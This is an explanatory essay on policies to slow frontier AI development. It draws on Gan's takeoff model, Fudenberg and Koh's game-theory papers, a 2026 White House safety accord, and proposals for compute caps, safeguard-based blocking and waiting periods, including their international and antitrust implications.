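In Gan's takeoff model, three racing labs reach the end of the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% probability of a catastrophe. A common rule that sets one research share for all three labs, at the level that maximises their joint payoff, lengthens the takeoff to 69 months and lowers that probability to 6%.

The best common share is 0.06% of each lab's computing, compared with 50% in the race. The labs still finish because their computing doubles every six months. By month 69, 0.06% of a lab's computing is more than one and a half times all the computing it had at the start.

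The racing hurdle explains the large gap. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if it reduces cumulative hazard by at least 8.3%. Under a common rule, a reduction of 0.25% is enough, because some lab wins the prize whatever the pace.

The joint payoff counts only what the labs stand to earn and leaves out customers, so the 69 months are not a recommendation. If the rule may postpone the end of the takeoff by at most 12 months, the best common share is 7.7% and the probability of a catastrophe is 47%. This achieves about 40% of the reduction possible without a time limit, for less than a quarter of the delay. If the probability at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule without a time limit lowers it to 3.8%.

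A single lab achieves much less by holding back, as the table shows.

| Research share of the restrained lab | Rivals' research share | Probability of catastrophe if one lab holds back | If all three do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

The rivals slow down a little, because a lab that has nearly stopped barely competes for the prize. But one lab limiting itself achieves only 27 to 30% of the reduction that the same limit on every lab would, and that lab bears nearly all of the competitive loss. Under Gan's contest formula, a lab that cuts its research to 5% reduces its chance of winning the prize from one in three to about 14%. Cutting it to 0.06% reduces the chance to about 1%.

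A voluntary pledge by all three labs would not hold in the model either. At the shared pace, another month of delay is worth far less than 8.3%, so each would gain by speeding up again.

Requiring more safety work also lowers the risk much less without a common limit on research. If every lab must devote 25% of its computing to safety, the probability of a catastrophe falls only to 53.6%, but adding a common research limit lowers it to 4.1%. Part of the difference arises because the labs respond to the safety requirement by putting all their remaining computing into research. Had they kept research at 50%, the probability would have fallen to about 46%, so the faster research cancels about a quarter of the reduction.

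In Gan's model, labs would also slow to the same pace as under a common rule if they all published their capability findings immediately, because none could get ahead. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and their findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model excludes.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed an agreement on AI safety. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It asks each company for four layers of protection:

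1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent board committee that oversees the results.

The accord sets no penalties and no limit on how fast the companies develop AI. Its text says that Congress or regulators might later turn the four layers into law, but such a law would still let each company set its own pace. In Gan's model, the labs therefore keep putting half their computing into research and finish in 18 months.

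The audits could still lower the risk by getting companies to do more safety work or to do it better. The 25% safety share gives a rough idea of what doing more might achieve. To estimate the effect of better work, suppose that audits make safety research 25% more productive. If companies kept the same pace, the probability of a catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But they would respond by raising their research share to 61%, so the probability would fall only to 66%. The model doesn't cover how well the audits themselves would work.

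Critics doubt that the companies will audit themselves strictly. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. A company with that freedom is unlikely to raise its safety share fivefold, so the fall to 53.6% is probably optimistic. Amodei views the accord more favorably, noting that it advocates steps similar to the embedded evaluators Anthropic had already promised.

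### When developers might slow down without a rule

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In two papers, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh examine whether companies willing to pause if their competitors do need an enforceable agreement.

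In Gan's model, each lab chooses a research share once and keeps it, so it can't respond when a rival speeds up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any moment, anywhere from a full pause to racing. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, more slowly than the capability of a racing firm. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the level that safety knowledge can handle. Above that level, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk grows as the leading firm gets further ahead of safety knowledge. A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

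Suppose racing makes both firms' profits grow by 10% a year, and safety knowledge advances half as fast as the firms can race. If both keep to the safe pace, their profits grow by 5% a year without danger. If they race, their profits grow faster but may end at any time. With a constant hazard above the safe level, pacing is better for both when

yearly hazard > (1 − speed of safety) × yearly profit growth when racing

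With these numbers, the hazard has to exceed (1 − 0.5) × 10%, or 5% a year. If safety advances at 80% of racing speed, the threshold falls to 2% a year.

The firms can keep to the safe pace without a contract because each watches the other. A firm that speeds up gains nothing if its rival matches it at once, since both are then simply racing, which is worse for both. Fudenberg and Koh find three cases:

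- When the danger is low, the firms race.
- When it is intermediate, racing and pacing can both sustain themselves. A firm that expects its rival to race will race, and one that expects restraint will hold back.
- When it is high, only pacing survives. The danger depends on the more capable firm, so a leader can reduce it by stopping, even if the other firm is still catching up.

Faster safety progress and more patient firms also favour pacing. But firms may still race at some levels of danger even when safety progress is nearly as fast as racing, so better safety research can't entirely replace coordination.

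Hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. If rivals see a firm's model only when it is deployed, the firm can break the safe pace and build a lead before they respond, and a longer lag allows a larger lead. AI companies do use new models internally well before release. Embedded evaluators could shorten the lag if they told rivals, or at least a common regulator, how far each company had got. The White House Accord does not require companies to publish their audit results.

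*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance their technology until they choose to stop, after which they cannot start again. The danger comes from developing stronger technology, so stopping ends it while the firms keep earning from what they have built. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends no later than the point at which a firm would stop even if it believed its rival was about to stop too. A firm that stops at that point knows its rival will see it stop and have no reason to continue.

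This reasoning fails if firms are slow to detect that a rival has stopped. A firm that stops then falls behind for a long time before its rival reacts, so neither wants to stop, and in some equilibria both race until a disaster occurs. With faster detection, both eventually stop, but each would prefer to stop second, after confirming that the other has. Under some conditions, the expected overshoot has an upper bound proportional to the average detection time, so cutting that time from four weeks to one lowers the bound by three quarters.

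Whether the firms stop also depends on trust, because each may suspect that its rival will never stop, whatever the danger. With low trust, both always race to disaster. With intermediate trust, they may either stop at once or race to disaster. A race between two reasonable firms becomes very unlikely only with high trust. At intermediate trust, faster detection can backfire because each firm may lose so little by waiting for the other to stop first that neither stops. Detection then has to become faster still before stopping is viable again.

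These papers weaken Gan's conclusion that a voluntary pledge on speed can't hold, which depends on labs being unable to react to each other. But instead of a legal rule, they rely on two demanding assumptions, that there are only two firms and that both know how large the danger is. Real developers disagree about the danger, and a company that thinks it is low will race even if its rival is right to be afraid. When OpenAI paused part of its training in August, for example, Anthropic carried on, as if the danger were too low to make matching the pause worthwhile.

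### Three designs for a binding rule

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing means in practice, and warns that policymakers will turn to a flawed version if supporters of pacing don't work out a better one. The main proposals differ in what they delay and in what an inspector would have to find.

| Design | What it delays | How a breach would show |
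|---|---|---|
| Blocking until safeguards match capability | Training or use of a model whose safeguards fall short | An auditor rejects the safety argument, or finds a model in use without approval |
| Cap on research computing | All capability research, from the day the cap starts | Audited records show too large a share, or chips that nobody can account for |
| Waiting period | Use of each new model to build more capable ones | Usage records show the model doing research too early |

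Amodei prefers the first. Lifland quotes his proposal that the government should be able to block releases, internal training and internal use that pose an unacceptable risk to the public, under a well-defined process that avoids arbitrary or secret decisions. In the first of his two essays on pacing, Amodei explains that pacing means making sure that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm it. It does not mean halting training. Under a rule of this kind, the delay ends when a company's safeguards work, so a company that built them early loses no time.

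A rule that makes developers wait until their safeguards are ready doesn't delay them all equally. If one company's safeguards are ready and another's need three more months, the second loses three months relative to the first. This gives developers a strong incentive to prepare safeguards in advance, but also to argue with the auditor or test less thoroughly.

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's reasons against relying on such a rule. The rule could stop a company only once it has, or nearly has, a dangerous model, and by then somebody might steal the model or the recipe for it. Nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a model capable of serious harm is safe, so auditors would have to rely on judgement while under pressure to let development continue. They might approve dangerous models, favour some companies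 over others, or block a model for so long that an adversary gets ahead. A promise to stop later is also less convincing to other companies and countries than a costly slowdown now. Lifland nevertheless supports giving the government the power to block models, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's interests against their own.

The AI Futures Project would rather limit the computing that goes into capability research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that each company log every job on its chips, sort the jobs into capability research and everything else, and publish the totals after an independent audit. In their example, a company puts 64% of its computing into capability research and 19% into serving customers. They estimate that capping capability research at 15% of computing from January 2027 would delay the intelligence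 explosion, a period of very rapid progress driven by AI research on AI, by about a year.

Gan's formula gives a similar result. Cutting the share of computing used for research from 64% to 15% lengthens an 18-month takeoff by about nine months. The delay is limited because the cap is a percentage of a growing total. If computing doubles every six months, 15% of the total after 13 months is as much as 64% was at the start. Westover mentions a stricter version that limits research computing to 10% of what companies spent at the end of 2026. That limit would not loosen as companies bought more chips.

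A cap requires agreement about what counts as capability research, though not about how dangerous a particular model is. Larsen and Dean admit that capability research is hard to define. They would count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety, because otherwise a company could relabel its capability research as safety work. The same overlap matters in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, which finds that fixing the shares of compute before anyone knows which safety methods will work does little harm, unless safety work also advances capability.

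Both sides partly accept waiting periods as a compromise. Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would add several months of delay over a whole takeoff, mostly near the end. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge compute caps to be about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. They would ideally use both, because a cap slows progress immediately while a long lag has more lasting benefits. They were responding to the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, who prefers blocking internal use of models to moving computing away from research. They consider the choice close enough that political feasibility should decide it.

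Larsen and Dean argue that nearly every form of pacing benefits from a verified account of all of a company's computing, because a company could break any of these rules on computers that nobody monitors. Such an account would also shorten the time needed to detect a breach, which is an important factor in Fudenberg and Koh's models. It would not show whether a model's safeguards are good enough, so a breach of a blocking rule would still be the hardest to prove.

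### Rivals abroad

A US law binds every developer in the United States but none in China. Raschka estimates that the best Chinese open-weight model trails by 93 days. A US rule that delays progress by four months could therefore erase that lead.

The more Chinese progress relies on American models, the less of its lead the US loses by delaying. AI Futures Project argues that a US slowdown also slows China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. If each month of US delay slows China by half a month, a four-month delay would shorten a 93-day lead by two months, leaving about one month.

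Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the real US advantage is computing, of which it has about nine times as much as China. If US companies obeyed a 15% research cap while Chinese companies put 64% of their computing into research, the United States as a whole would still have about twice as much research computing. Parrack also considers the objection that China might pool its computing while US companies cannot. Four US companies with equal shares of the US total would each have only about half as much research computing as a single Chinese project. The advantage would also shrink if export controls failed.

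According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei responds that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei asks Congress for three bills, including one on chip security. Lifland considers this inadequate because the US lead is far shorter than the slowdown safety would require. On this view, a domestic rule mainly provides time to negotiate an international one.

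Governments that don't trust each other would need ways to check compliance with an international rule. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes what such checks might prove, for example that a particular set of chips is only running finished models and not training new ones. Researchers are still developing and testing these methods.

### Competition law

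Rival companies that agree to improve their products more slowly may break antitrust law. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust liability so they could slow down together. The administration's reply suggests that it saw the request as an attempt to keep competitors out.

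That suspicion has some basis. A limit on the share of computing used for research can protect the largest company, because a challenger can no longer make up for having fewer chips by devoting a larger share of them to research. A company with half the leader's computing can match the leader's research computing by using 60% of its total for research while the leader uses 30%. If both are capped at 15%, the smaller company has only half as much computing for research as the leader.

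Gan suggests separating agreements on safety standards and the pace of research from agreements on prices or output. US Department of Justice guidance already applies a "rule of reason" to some joint research and standard-setting, weighing benefits against harm to competition. A joint slowdown might still fail that test. A law that imposes the slowdown avoids much of the problem, since companies have to comply with it instead of agreeing on a pace among themselves. It could still favour incumbents, so lawmakers might exempt small developers until they approach the frontier.

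### Benefits that arrive later

A rule that applies to every developer can keep them from losing their place in the race, but the public still has to wait longer for AI's benefits. IFP, a US think tank, warns that slowing AI could postpone economic growth and new cures, and proposes slowing only if automated AI research passes thresholds that indicate severe risk. Companies would then move resources from the risky research to other uses, such as serving customers. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, feels the same urgency but still wants to slow down.

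In Larsen and Dean's example, moving computing out of capability research during the delay raises customers' share from 19% to 51%, so more people can use existing models. But customers also wait longer for better models, and Gan's model can't show whether they gain overall because it doesn't include prices or demand.

Whether a rule that delays every developer saves lives on balance depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose powerful AI would prevent 30 million deaths a year, about half of all deaths worldwide, and a rule postpones it by four months. Roughly 10 million people would die who could have been saved. To save as many in expectation, the rule would have to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by about 0.12 percentage points. If that chance is 25%, a rule that removes a tenth of it achieves about 20 times the necessary reduction. The same proportional cut falls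 slightly short if the chance is 1%. People who disagree about a common rule may therefore agree on how many deaths the delay would fail to prevent, and differ mainly on how likely a catastrophe is or whether developers would use the extra months to prevent one.
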